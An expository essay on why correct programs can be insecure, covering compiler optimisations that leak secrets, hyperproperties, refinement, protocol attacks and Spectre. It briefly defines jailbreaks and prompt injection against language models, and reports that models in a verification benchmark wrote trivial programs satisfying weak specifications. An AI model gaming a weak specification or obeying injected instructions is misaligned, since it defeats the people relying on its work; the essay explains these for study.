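# Program Correctness and Program Security, and Why the Difference Matters for Machine Learning

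## What it means for a program to be correct, and what it means for it to be secure

A program is correct if it does what its specification says it should do. It is secure if it keeps protecting what matters even when an intelligent opponent chooses its inputs and the conditions it runs under. A correct program can therefore be insecure. The difference has become pressing for machine learning because developers judge a trained model mostly by how often it gives the right answer on a set of examples, while an attacker looks for an input on which it gives a wrong one.

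### Specifications and correctness

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must and must not do, precise enough that someone can check the program's behaviour against it. Even a task as simple as sorting needs one. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives a full specification of sorting in the language of Rocq, a tool that checks mathematical proofs. For every list of numbers, the output must be in increasing order, and it must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, possibly rearranged. Without the second condition, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Without the first, a routine that returns its input unchanged would pass. If "the same numbers" meant only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, a routine could turn 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5 and pass,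 so the Rocq definition also requires each number to occur equally often in both.

Many specifications also restrict the inputs. A *precondition* says what must hold before the program runs, and a *postcondition* says what must hold of the result. A program P is then correct if

for every input x: Pre(x) implies Post(x, P(x)).

One usually also wants a proof that the program finishes. If an input is outside the precondition, any behavior satisfies the formula. Binary search finds a number in a list by repeatedly halving the stretch where it could be. It works only if the list is in order, so its precondition has to require this. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how faithfully a formal specification captures a description in ordinary language, uses binary search to show how a precondition can be wrong. One faulty precondition requires each number to be strictly larger than the last, which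 excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Another allows the unsorted list 3, 2, 3. Postconditions can also be too strict or too loose. An attacker who chooses the input can choose one that violates the precondition.

A program is *correct* if its behaviour matches its specification, so a correct program can be useless if the specification is poor. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs together with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met given specifications. They then inspected a random sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Where a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models wrote one and proved that it met the specification.

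*Testing* a program means running it on some inputs and comparing the outputs with what the specification requires. *Verification* means proving the formula above for all inputs at once. Tests can reveal a bug but can rarely rule one out, because there are too many inputs to try. There are about 2 × 10^96 lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone. Verification avoids this problem but takes a great deal of labour. It also relies more heavily on the specification, and Michael (2026), in *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, warns that specifications are usually hard to get right, and that it can be hard even to say what a "correct" one would be.

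### The adversary

A function that checks a password seems to have a shorter specification than the sorting routine. It must answer yes if a guess equals the stored password, and no otherwise. But the function exists to keep out attackers who don't know the password, and they are not part of the specification. An attacker may try a million guesses, steal the file that stores the passwords, or measure how long the function takes to reject a guess. That timing can reveal the password even if every answer is correct.

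Such a person is an *adversary*, or attacker, who chooses inputs or circumstances to make a system fail in a way that serves them. That choice matters more than the motive. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* lists theft, blackmail, fun and fame among the motives, and also counts people an organisation hires to test its defences.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes how an adversary changes the task of programming. Its subject is cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines establish who they are talking to. These are hard to get right even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Needham co-designed one in 1978, and it was seventeen years before Lowe found the flaw in it. Someone whom Alice contacts in good faith can relay her messages to Bob and pass himself off as Alice. Anderson and Needham attribute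 the difficulty to an opponent who controls the network, so that designing a protocol means programming a computer whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, and contrasted it with the more common job of programming Murphy's computer, named after the adage that whatever can go wrong will.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that a reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, whereas a secure one has to work despite an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. Because the adversary can repeat an attack, even a very rare fault matters. Suppose that one input in a trillion triggers a fault. A service that handles a million random requests a day would meet that input about once in 2,700 years,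 but an adversary who searches for it and finds it can send it every day.

This is also why a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of security. Attackers try to steer a system into states that ordinary use doesn't reach. Lampson points out in *Computer Security in the Real World* that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use takes a system into very few of its possible states.

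Anderson and Needham describe a bank fraud that is a simple example of an attacker steering a system into failure. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night while the mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine compared the PIN that the customer typed with the one on the strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money. Wear on a magnetic strip would hardly ever produce another customer's account number and leave the PIN intact, but the thief did this deliberately and then taught others how to do it.

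### Threat models

No system is secure against an adversary who can do everything, so a claim of security needs limits. A *threat model* sets these limits by specifying who the adversary is, what they know and can do, and what needs protection. Michael asks whether the adversary is running a program on the same machine, has physical access to the computer, or is working from a distance, and what the defenders are trying to protect.

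Security goals usually fall under three headings, which the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* sets out for federal agencies. *Confidentiality* means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information. *Integrity* means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. *Availability* means that people can get at it reliably and on time. Lampson adds accountability, which means knowing who has had access to what. He notes that priorities differ by field, with the military worrying most about secrecy and telephone companies about availability.

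For the password function, confidentiality means that no outsider learns the password, integrity means that no outsider replaces it, and availability means that its owner can still log in. These goals can conflict. For example, locking an account after five wrong guesses protects the password against guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username easily lock that user out. Whether the lock is an improvement depends on what the users stand to lose. A private messaging service might accept it, but an online shop might not, because it could lose a sale whenever a customer is locked out.

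### Three meanings of "secure"

Even with a threat model on the table, people mean different things by the word. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three definitions of a system's security:

1. its ability to withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some fixed period;
2. its ability to withstand all possible attacks;
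3. its ability to withstand every attack that is feasible for attackers with specified powers of computation and observation.

Many academics, they write, lean towards the third. Non-experts who hear that someone has "proved" a system secure tend to assume the second.

From here on, security means the third definition, the ability to keep stated protections in force against an adversary with stated knowledge and powers. The first definition is close to what a buyer of security wants, and Lampson argues that security outside computing works much like this: locks discourage casual intruders, the police deal with some of the rest, and people accept small losses because perfect defences cost too much. But one can apply that definition only after the fact, and it doesn't distinguish strength from luck, since an unlocked house would count as secure until someone burgled it. The second definition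 is too strict for any system to meet, because, as Lampson says, the easiest way in is often to bribe an insider.

The third definition yields claims that somebody can check in advance and show to be false, but each claim covers only attackers who fit the description. Murray and van Oorschot work through a proof that programs running on a certain family of ARM processors cannot leak information to one another. The mathematical model behind the proof tracks registers and memory but has no clock, so the theorem holds only against an attacker who cannot measure time. The proof is still valid, but anyone relying on it needs to consider whether the attackers they expect can measure time.

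### Trained models as programs

A trained model is also a program. It takes an input, performs a long calculation on it and returns an output. Unlike most programs, it gets its behaviour partly from training. Programmers write only the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure sets its many adjustable values, called *parameters*.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes the stages of machine learning. In the most familiar kind of training, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs of road signs with the name of each sign. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make a measure of error, the *loss*, as small as it can on those examples. Developers then try the model on examples kept out of training, the *test set*, and the share it gets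 right is its *test accuracy*. They then use the model on new inputs without answers. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign, as one can for what makes a list sorted, so the examples have to take the place of that rule.

A large language model goes through more stages. In *pre-training*, it learns from a vast body of text, typically by predicting how a passage continues. In *fine-tuning*, its developers adapt it to particular tasks. When someone uses the model, its input is the *prompt*, which may combine the developer's instructions, the user's request, and documents or web pages that the system has fetched. Developers also connect these models to tools so that they can browse the web or run commands on a computer. A model set up this way is called an *agent*.

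Three kinds of attack on trained models have their own names. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong, such as a doctored stop sign that an image-recognition system labels as a speed limit sign. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user, who is the attacker in this case, writes to get a language model past its developer's restrictions on its output, such as refusals to help with something harmful. *Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to make it act against its user, who is the victim if the model obeys. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the shorter term more broadly.)

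The questions in a threat model apply to machine learning with little change. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the adversary may only be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study this case because it tests a model against the worst adversary it could face. Some adversaries can also tamper with the training examples, which has no close counterpart for the sorting routine.

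### The two properties side by side

A program is correct if it satisfies a given specification. A system is secure if its stated protections for a given set of interests hold against every attack within an adversary's stated powers. Security is defined for the whole system because the hardware and the other programs on the machine can determine whether an attack succeeds as much as the program itself can.

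A proof that a program meets its specification, as Michael observes, always stays true of that program and that specification. A proof of security, however, has to change when the threats change or when the people who depend on the system need something different from it. The password function can stay on a server unchanged for ten years, correct the whole time, and stop being secure on the day an attacker gets their own program onto the same machine.

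## How a correct program can be insecure

The clearest examples come from compilers. A *compiler* translates the *source code* that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also *optimise* the program, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space. An optimisation is correct if the rewritten program gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Researchers have proved many standard optimisations correct, but some of these make secure programs insecure.

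### The password that stays in memory

The following C routine, adapted from *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2016), reads a password, uses it and then erases it.

```c
void foo() {
    int x;
    x = read_password();
    use(x);
    x = 0;               // erase the password
}
```

The variable `x` occupies a few bytes of the *stack*, the region of memory where functions keep their local variables while they run. When `foo` finishes, the processor moves a marker that shows where the free part of the stack begins, but it doesn't wipe the bytes that held `x`. The old contents stay until a later function happens to overwrite them, which is why the programmer added the last line.

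An optimising compiler looks for assignments whose values nothing will ever read. After `x = 0` the function ends and `x` goes out of use, so no later instruction can read the zero. Compiler writers call such an assignment a *dead store*, and the compiler deletes it to save an instruction. The program that actually runs is then equivalent to this one:

```c
void foo() {
    int x;
    x = read_password();
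    use(x);
}
```

Both versions give the same outputs on every input, so comparing outputs would not reveal the change. But the second version leaves the password on the stack. An attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the program that lets them read its memory can read the password, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

This optimisation is called *dead store elimination*. GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers, performs it by default once the programmer turns optimisation on. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCC could delete a line in the Linux kernel's random-number code that zeroed a buffer of sensitive data. The kernel developers replaced the line with `memzero_explicit`, a function meant to survive optimisation, but later had to patch that function twice, once because of GCC and once because of another compiler, Clang.

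### The correctness-security gap

D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named the problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. The gap appears when an optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee that the source code provided. They identify three classes of the gap.

*Persistent state* is data that stays in memory for longer, or in more places, than the programmer intended. The password is one example. In another, the source code loads a secret only after checking that the program has the right privileges. If the code is compiled on the assumption that the check will usually succeed, the compiled program may load the secret before the check and wipe it if the check fails. The final result is the same, but the secret now enters memory even when the program lacks the privileges.

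*Undefined behaviour.* The C standard places no requirements on a program that performs certain operations, such as pushing a signed integer past its largest value. Compilers therefore assume that such operations never happen. Suppose a programmer tries to catch an overflow with `if (x + 10 < x)`, expecting a number that grows too large to wrap round to a negative one. If overflow never happens, the condition is always false, so the compiler deletes the check. If the check protected a request for memory, an attacker may be able to supply a huge number and make the program write past the end of a buffer that is too small.

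A *side channel* leaks information through something other than a program's outputs, such as its running time. A programmer may give two branches of a program equal work so that timing doesn't reveal which one ran. But if one branch computes the same expression three times, the compiler can compute it once and reuse the result. That branch then runs faster, and an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can tell which branch ran.

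The overflow example is the most open to dispute. Undefined behaviour works like a violated precondition, so a compiler developer can fairly object that the source program was never correct. This objection does not apply to the password example, because every line of `foo` has a well-defined meaning in C.

The disputable kind seems to be more common. Xu and colleagues spent about 1,500 person-hours studying 4,827 selected compiler bug reports and Linux patches, and found 122 security bugs that compilers had introduced without violating any language specification. In 95 of these, the compiler assumed something that wasn't true of the program, most often that it contained no undefined behaviour. The other 27 involved security properties that the language specification doesn't cover, such as how long a secret stays in memory. Those 27 are probably an undercount. Only two came from the compilers'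 own bug trackers, where developers usually mark such reports "invalid", and Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers who understand this kind of problem don't bother to report it there.

*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, broader collection of 280 small C programs in which a compiler's action harms security. Only eight of them mainly involve the handling of sensitive data. But the collection's definition of such harm also covers compiler bugs, so the total doesn't measure the gap between correctness and security.

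The evidence for side channels comes from cryptographic software, whose developers try hard to avoid them. They write *constant-time* code, in which the path through the program and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on a secret. For example, to choose between `x` and `y` according to a secret bit, they avoid `if` and compute `(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)`, where `mask` is all ones or all zeros. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) compiled eight such libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang. It then ran the compiled code with different secret keys, in 44,604 experiments, and looked for differences in the path taken or the memory addresses used.

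Schneider and colleagues found that compilers recognise some of these arithmetic tricks and turn them back into branches or memory accesses that depend on the secret. They found this on every type of processor and at every optimisation level, even in source code that its developers had formally verified to be free of such side channels. They didn't try to determine which of these operations an attacker could exploit, and some may be harmless. Still, the compiled program lacked a property that the developers had verified in the source code.

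### What compiler proofs leave out

According to D'Silva and colleagues, the correctness proofs didn't rule this out because they model the state of the program but not that of the machine that runs it.

A proof that two programs are equivalent always assumes an observer. Suppose one program sets `x = 5` and then `y = x + 1`, while another sets `x = 3` and then `y = x + 3`. Both end with `y` equal to 6, so they are equivalent to an observer who sees only `y`, but not to one who sees `x`. D'Silva and colleagues point out that work on compilers usually leaves the choice of observer implicit.

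For C, the observer sees the idealised computer described in the language standard, which has variables, a stack and a store of other memory. When a function returns on this computer, its local variables vanish, and the computer has no clock or power meter. On a real computer, their bytes stay in memory and every instruction takes time. The proofs are valid for the idealised computer, but attackers have access to the real one. The ARM processor proof that Murray and van Oorschot examined had a similar limit, because its model also had no clock.

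### How hard it is to check for leaks

If the proofs use the wrong observer, one remedy is to choose a better observer and check each optimisation again. Deng and Namjoshi worked out how hard that would be. They divide a program's inputs into secret and public inputs. Their attacker sees the program's outputs and the final values of its variables, which represent the memory it leaves behind. A *leaky triple* for a program consists of two different secrets *a* and *b* and a public input *c* that let the attacker tell the two secrets apart. The attacker can do this if the runs on (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *c*) produce different outputs, or if both runs finish and some variable ends with different values.

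Now suppose that a compiler transforms program P into program Q.

- The transformation is *correct* if P and Q give the same sequence of outputs on every input.
- The transformation is *secure* if every leaky triple for Q is also a leaky triple for P.

In the original version of `foo`, `x` ends as 0 whether the password is 1234 or 9876. After the compiler removes the erasure, `x` ends as 1234 in one run and 9876 in the other. As long as `use(x)` doesn't reveal the password, the two passwords form a new leaky triple, so the transformation is correct but insecure. The definition compares Q with P, so if P already leaks, a transformation still counts as secure when Q leaks in the same way.

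A compiler could try to check its own work for new leaks, but this is much harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi suppose that a checker receives P, Q and a list of the dead stores that the compiler removed. To check correctness, it confirms that the two programs are identical apart from the listed stores, and repeats the analysis that showed those stores to be dead. This takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length.

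| Kind of program | Checking correctness | Checking security |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state, without loops | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Finite-state, with loops | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| General | polynomial time | undecidable |

A *finite-state* program can be in only a limited number of configurations, though that number may be enormous. A hundred yes-or-no variables allow about 10^30 configurations.

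*Co-NP-complete* means roughly that a "no" is easy to confirm and a "yes" is not. If the transformation is insecure, a single leaky triple proves it, and anyone can check that triple by running the programs. If it is secure, the checker has to be sure that no such triple exists, and a 64-bit secret alone has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for this one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

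*PSPACE-complete* problems are at least as hard, and probably harder. A computer can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, but every known method can take astronomically long. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can give the right answer for every program, however long the algorithm runs.

The proof of hardness is short. Take any program R that has no inputs or outputs. Let h be a secret bit and l an ordinary variable that starts as false, and consider these two programs:

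P: R; l := h; l := false

Q: R; l := h

The last assignment in P is a dead store, so removing it is correct. If R eventually stops, the removal is insecure, because Q leaves the secret in l, whereas P leaves false there. If R runs forever, neither program reaches the assignments, so nothing leaks and the removal is secure. Deciding whether the removal is secure therefore means deciding whether R stops. That question is PSPACE-complete for finite-state programs. For programs in general, it is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936.

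Security is not always harder to check than correctness. Correctness is easy to check here because the checker receives a list of the changes and only has to confirm that nothing reads the deleted values. For two arbitrary programs, it is also undecidable whether they give the same outputs.

The hardness results also apply only to a checker that must always be exactly right. A compiler can avoid them by being cautious, as Deng and Namjoshi's version of dead store elimination does. It uses *taint analysis*, which marks every variable whose value might depend on a secret, and it removes a dead store only if one of a few conditions guarantees that the removal is safe. For instance, if `x = 0` is followed by `x = 5`, the compiler can remove the first store because the second will overwrite the password anyway. In `foo`, none of the conditions holds, so the compiler keeps the erasure. Deng and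 Namjoshi prove that this procedure never adds a leak and that its taint analysis runs in polynomial time. Because the procedure is cautious, it keeps some stores that it could safely remove.

Besides eliminating dead stores, most modern compilers rewrite programs so that each variable receives a value only once. In `foo`, this splits `x` into two variables, `x1` for the password and `x2` for the zero. If the compiler stores them in different places in memory, the zero doesn't overwrite the password, even when the compiler keeps the erasure.

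Programmers can protect a variable with the C keyword `volatile`, which tells the compiler to keep every assignment to it. Deng and Namjoshi consider this a poor solution because the programmer has to foresee the leak and know enough about the compiler to choose the right fix. The keyword also stops the compiler from removing assignments that are safe to remove. D'Silva and colleagues add that compilers have translated `volatile` incorrectly.

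### Why one run is not enough

The deeper reason for the gap has nothing to do with compilers. Call one complete execution of a system, from start to finish, a *run*. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, start from the kind of requirement that program verification traditionally deals with, which they call a *trace property*. It is a set of allowed runs. If T is the set of all runs that a system can produce, the system satisfies the property P when

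T ⊆ P,

that is, when every run in T is also in P. An example is the rule that a program must never write to the network after it has read a file. One can judge each run by itself, and a single bad run proves a violation. The correctness formula for sorting, which compares one input with its own output, also has this form.

Confidentiality is different because it depends on what a program would have printed if the secret had been different. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints 1. If it always prints 1, the output reveals nothing, but if it would have printed 0 for the other value of the bit, the output reveals the whole secret. The run in which it prints 1 can look exactly the same in both cases.

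*Noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. For a program that always behaves the same way on the same inputs, one can write it as

for all secrets a and b and every public input c: Obs(P(a, c)) = Obs(P(b, c)),

where Obs stands for whatever the outsider can see. The formula compares two runs. If Obs covers the outputs and the memory left behind, and every run finishes, then any violation of it is one of Deng and Namjoshi's leaky triples.

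Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Formally it is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if its own set of runs is one of them:

T ∈ **H**.

Hyperproperties can also express requirements other than secrecy, such as keeping the average response time over all runs below one second, since a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Some robustness and privacy requirements for trained models also compare runs. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties and not trace properties.

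One way to prove noninterference is to treat two copies of the program as a single larger program, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove that their visible outputs always agree. This agreement is an ordinary trace property of the larger program. Lamport and Schneider (2021) use this approach in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, with tools that engineers already use to verify designs in industry. However, even if a design is proved secure, the finished program may not be.

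### How refinement loses security

Programmers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open, then settle those choices step by step until they have a working program. Each step is a *refinement* if the new version produces only runs that the previous version allowed. Refinement preserves trace properties. If every run the specification allows is acceptable, then every run of the program is acceptable too, because the program produces no other runs.

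For hyperproperties the argument fails, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A system holds a secret bit and may output 0, 1 or the secret itself, with the choice left open. Whatever the secret is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so the system satisfies the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret. Here are two ways to implement it:

| | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
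|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Implementation that always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation that outputs the secret | 0 | 1 |

Both implementations use only runs that the specification allows, so both are refinements of it, even though one reveals nothing and the other reveals everything. An inspector who checked the leaking implementation one run at a time would never find a forbidden run.

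The same pattern appears when a compiler deletes the code that erases a password. The C standard does not specify which bytes a function leaves behind on the stack, so they may be zeros, random leftovers or the password. The compiler is therefore allowed to delete the erasure, even though this leaves the password on the stack.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, adapted from ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs apart on shared hardware. Suppose that program A may send messages to program B, but B must not pass any information to A. In the abstract specification, a message that arrives when B's queue is full disappears. One implementation instead returns an error to the sender. B can then signal to A by filling and emptying its own queue while A keeps trying to send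 and watches for errors. This implementation can still pass a standard refinement proof, because the proof may compare only the messages in the queues, not the error codes.

### Redefining refinement, and the cost

One could object that this shows only a poor choice of definition for refinement. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes that specialists speak of a "refinement paradox" and suggests that the name may be an overstatement. Refinement is supposed to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That is a fair defence of refinement, but it doesn't help someone who needs the finished program to keep a secret. Researchers have tried several repairs.

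One solution is to keep ordinary refinement and require a stricter form of security. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the requirement, so does every subset of it. For example, the requirement that all pairs of runs with the same public inputs look the same to an outsider is subset-closed, because removing runs can't create a pair that differs. Requirements that some matching run exist generally aren't, because refinement may remove that run.

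This restricts the specification, which can no longer leave open anything that an outsider can see. The system that may output 0 or 1 now fails, even though one of its implementations is harmless. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2012), in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, accepted this restriction for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code already had a proof of functional correctness. They chose a form of noninterference that refinement preserves, so that they could prove it for the abstract specification and carry it over to the code. They estimate that reasoning about the specification takes about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code. They covered 98% of the specification's functions in under 15 person-months, but had to make the rest more concrete because they were too abstract for reasoning about confidentiality.

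*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports the finished proof that the kernel keeps secrets, which covers all 8,830 lines of its C code. The earlier correctness proof had taken about 25 person-years and did not by itself establish this. The new theorem also required restrictions on the kernel's configuration, such as barring hardware devices from accessing memory directly. It assumes a correct compiler and excludes timing channels, so it does not rule out timing leaks like those that compilers introduced into cryptographic code.

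Another fix leaves the specification loose and makes each refinement step stricter. Sun and colleagues require every step of the implementation either to be invisible to the programs that shouldn't see it or to match a step of the specification that has the same status under the security policy. In their two case studies, this added little work to an ordinary refinement proof. With this method they also found two hidden channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, both already known from the single-core version. They don't treat timing as something a program can observe.

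Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* proposes the most radical change, "pop-refinement", in which a specification describes a set of acceptable programs instead of a set of acceptable runs. Such a specification can include any hyperproperty, and even limits on memory use. Each refinement step narrows the set of acceptable programs, which by definition preserves every requirement in the original specification. But somebody still has to think of each security requirement and state it at the start, and each step needs a proof that the remaining programs all meet it. Kestrel has published simple examples and plans more complex ones.

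Compiler researchers face the same choice about what to preserve. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, reviews a popular criterion called *full abstraction*, which requires that an attacker can tell two compiled programs apart exactly when the attacker can tell their source programs apart. Patrignani and Garg constructed a compiler that meets this condition but doesn't preserve confidentiality.

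*Misquoted No More* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a compiler of programs in F*, a language designed for verification. For any hostile code linked to the compiled program, there is source-level code that would produce exactly the same runs when linked to the original. Within what the model records, an attacker therefore gains nothing by attacking the compiled version instead of the original, and noninterference carries over to the compiled program.

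## Whether security can be written into the specification

For each compiler failure, someone noticed that the specification lacked a requirement, such as erasing the password from memory, added it, and set about proving it. This method can't produce a complete specification, because attackers keep inventing attacks and nobody can write a requirement against an attack that nobody has thought of. If it could, security would just be correctness against that specification. Some of the requirements would have to be hyperproperties, but a specification can contain those too.

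For one large and dangerous class of attacks, argues Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, nobody needs to.

### Subversion resistance for free

Chlipala's essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) is about attacks that let an outsider run their own code inside someone else's system. In a *buffer overflow*, a program copies input into memory too small to hold it, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may contain instructions. In *SQL injection*, the attacker types database commands where the program expects ordinary data. Some later techniques add no new instructions and instead run fragments of the program's own code in an order its programmers never intended. Because attackers keep finding new techniques, a defender who tried to list them all would always be behind.

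Chlipala's argument avoids the list. It has three premises:

1. Any useful specification forbids some behaviour that the machine could produce.
2. An attacker who could run their own code in the system could make it produce that behaviour.
3. A proof of correctness shows that no run of the system produces it.

It follows that no attacker can run their own code in the system.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the correct sum for every request, or only a positive answer. An attacker with code running inside the service could make it return zero, which violates both versions. A proof of either version therefore rules out every kind of code injection, including kinds that nobody has invented yet, although neither version mentions attackers. This holds even if an attacker only wants to send spam from the server and leave the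 sums alone, because the vulnerability that let them do so would also let them return zero.

This is a good argument, and the protection takes almost no extra work once the proof is done. Chlipala (2018) had already made the point in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, using a program that finds the shortest path through a network. One could prove that it returns a shortest path, that it returns some path, or just that it returns a list of points in the network. None of these theorems would hold if the program had a buffer overflow. He wrote that the most common vulnerabilities tend to disappear once somebody proves any theorem at all about a program.

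A theorem about a program can establish its security only if it covers every input the attacker can send, and a precondition may exclude some of those inputs.

The strength of the specification also starts to matter when an attacker gains less than full control. Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who can only overwrite some stored data. He reasons that either the data wasn't important or changing it gives the attacker an easy way to violate the specification. But if the adding service has only the weak specification, which requires positive answers, an attacker can turn a 5 into a 7, or make the service return the server's secret key as a positive number, without violating it. The exact specification forbids both. So a weak specification is enough to keep out injected code, but the specification must explicitly cover anything else the owner wants to protect.

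Chlipala concedes that people sometimes overlook a whole dimension of the specification, such as timing leaks. He also concedes that his reassurance doesn't extend to systems whose learned components are central to meeting the specification.

### Attacks that use only permitted behaviour

Sometimes the specification itself lets outsiders run code. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, describes a vulnerability in Log4J, a widely used Java logging library. The library had a feature, on by default, that could fetch Java objects from a server and load them. Anyone who could get their own text into the log could use it to load objects from a server they controlled. A proof that the library matched an accurate specification of this feature would have succeeded. In Chlipala's defence, a proof about a whole application that used the library ought to have failed, which would have drawn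 attention to the feature.

Other attackers never run code on the victim's machine. The Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978 is the classic case. It is meant to let Alice and Bob confirm that they are talking to each other. Each has a *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a *private key*, which only they hold and which decrypts it. Each also generates a new random number for the conversation, N_A for Alice and N_B for Bob.

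| Step | From and to | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | N_A, "Alice" | Bob |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | N_A, N_B | Alice |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | N_B | Bob |

When Alice gets N_A back, she concludes that Bob is there, because only Bob could have decrypted it. Bob concludes the same about Alice when he gets N_B back. Lowe discovered a flaw in this reasoning. His attack, as Anderson and Needham describe it, begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Charlie.

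| Step | From and to | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Charlie | N_A, "Alice" | Charlie |
| 2 | Charlie to Bob | N_A, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob to Charlie | N_A, N_B | Alice |
| 4 | Charlie to Alice | N_A, N_B | Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Charlie | N_B | Charlie |
| 6 | Charlie to Bob | N_B | Bob |

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice. He can't read Bob's reply, so he passes it to Alice unopened. It contains N_A, so Alice takes it for Charlie's answer. She decrypts N_B and sends it back encrypted for Charlie, which gives him the number he lacked. He forwards it, and Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to a trick John Conway suggested for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and relay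 their moves.

Alice and Bob followed the protocol exactly, and Charlie broke no encryption and ran no code on their machines. A proof that their programs implement the protocol would have been valid but would not have prevented the attack. The attack defeated the protocol's goal, which is that Bob should finish a conversation with "Alice" only if Alice meant to talk to Bob. A specification can include that goal, but whether the protocol achieves it depends on who else is taking part. The attack requires Alice to choose to talk to the attacker, so a dishonest user can carry it out but an outsider who merely controls the network can't.

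The fix is to put names in the messages. If Bob's reply also contains his name, Alice sees that it didn't come from Charlie and stops. Charlie can't write a substitute reply because he doesn't know N_B.

Murray and van Oorschot rightly cite Lowe's discovery as a success for formal methods, since his analysis caught an attack that years of reading had missed. But his model could show the attack only because the attacker in it was also a legitimate user with his own key.

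### When the machine differs from its model

A proof shows that a mathematical model of the machine never produces the forbidden behaviour. The real machine may still produce it if the model doesn't describe the machine accurately.

Memory chips hold bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows of cells. In a *row-hammer* attack, a program reads certain rows over and over until bits flip in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to change. Murray and van Oorschot point out that formal models assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Memory holds instructions as well as data, so an attacker who can flip the right bits may be able to alter a verified program, even though that change can't happen in the model. This is a counterexample to the claim that a proof keeps out foreign code, at least on hardware with the defect.

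*Spectre*, which became public in January 2018, exploits the way that processors save time. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a fragment of C:

```c
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i];
}
```

On the idealised computer of the C standard, this code reads `a[i]` only if `i` lies within the array. A modern processor predicts the outcome of the comparison and carries on before the comparison finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the result, but the data it read leaves a trace in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If the code then uses `r` to choose another address, an attacker can work out that address by timing later memory accesses, and so learn a value from outside the array. In 2017, someone could have modelled the cache, proved that this code affects only the parts of the cache belonging to its own variables, and wrongly believed that the proof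 held for real processors.

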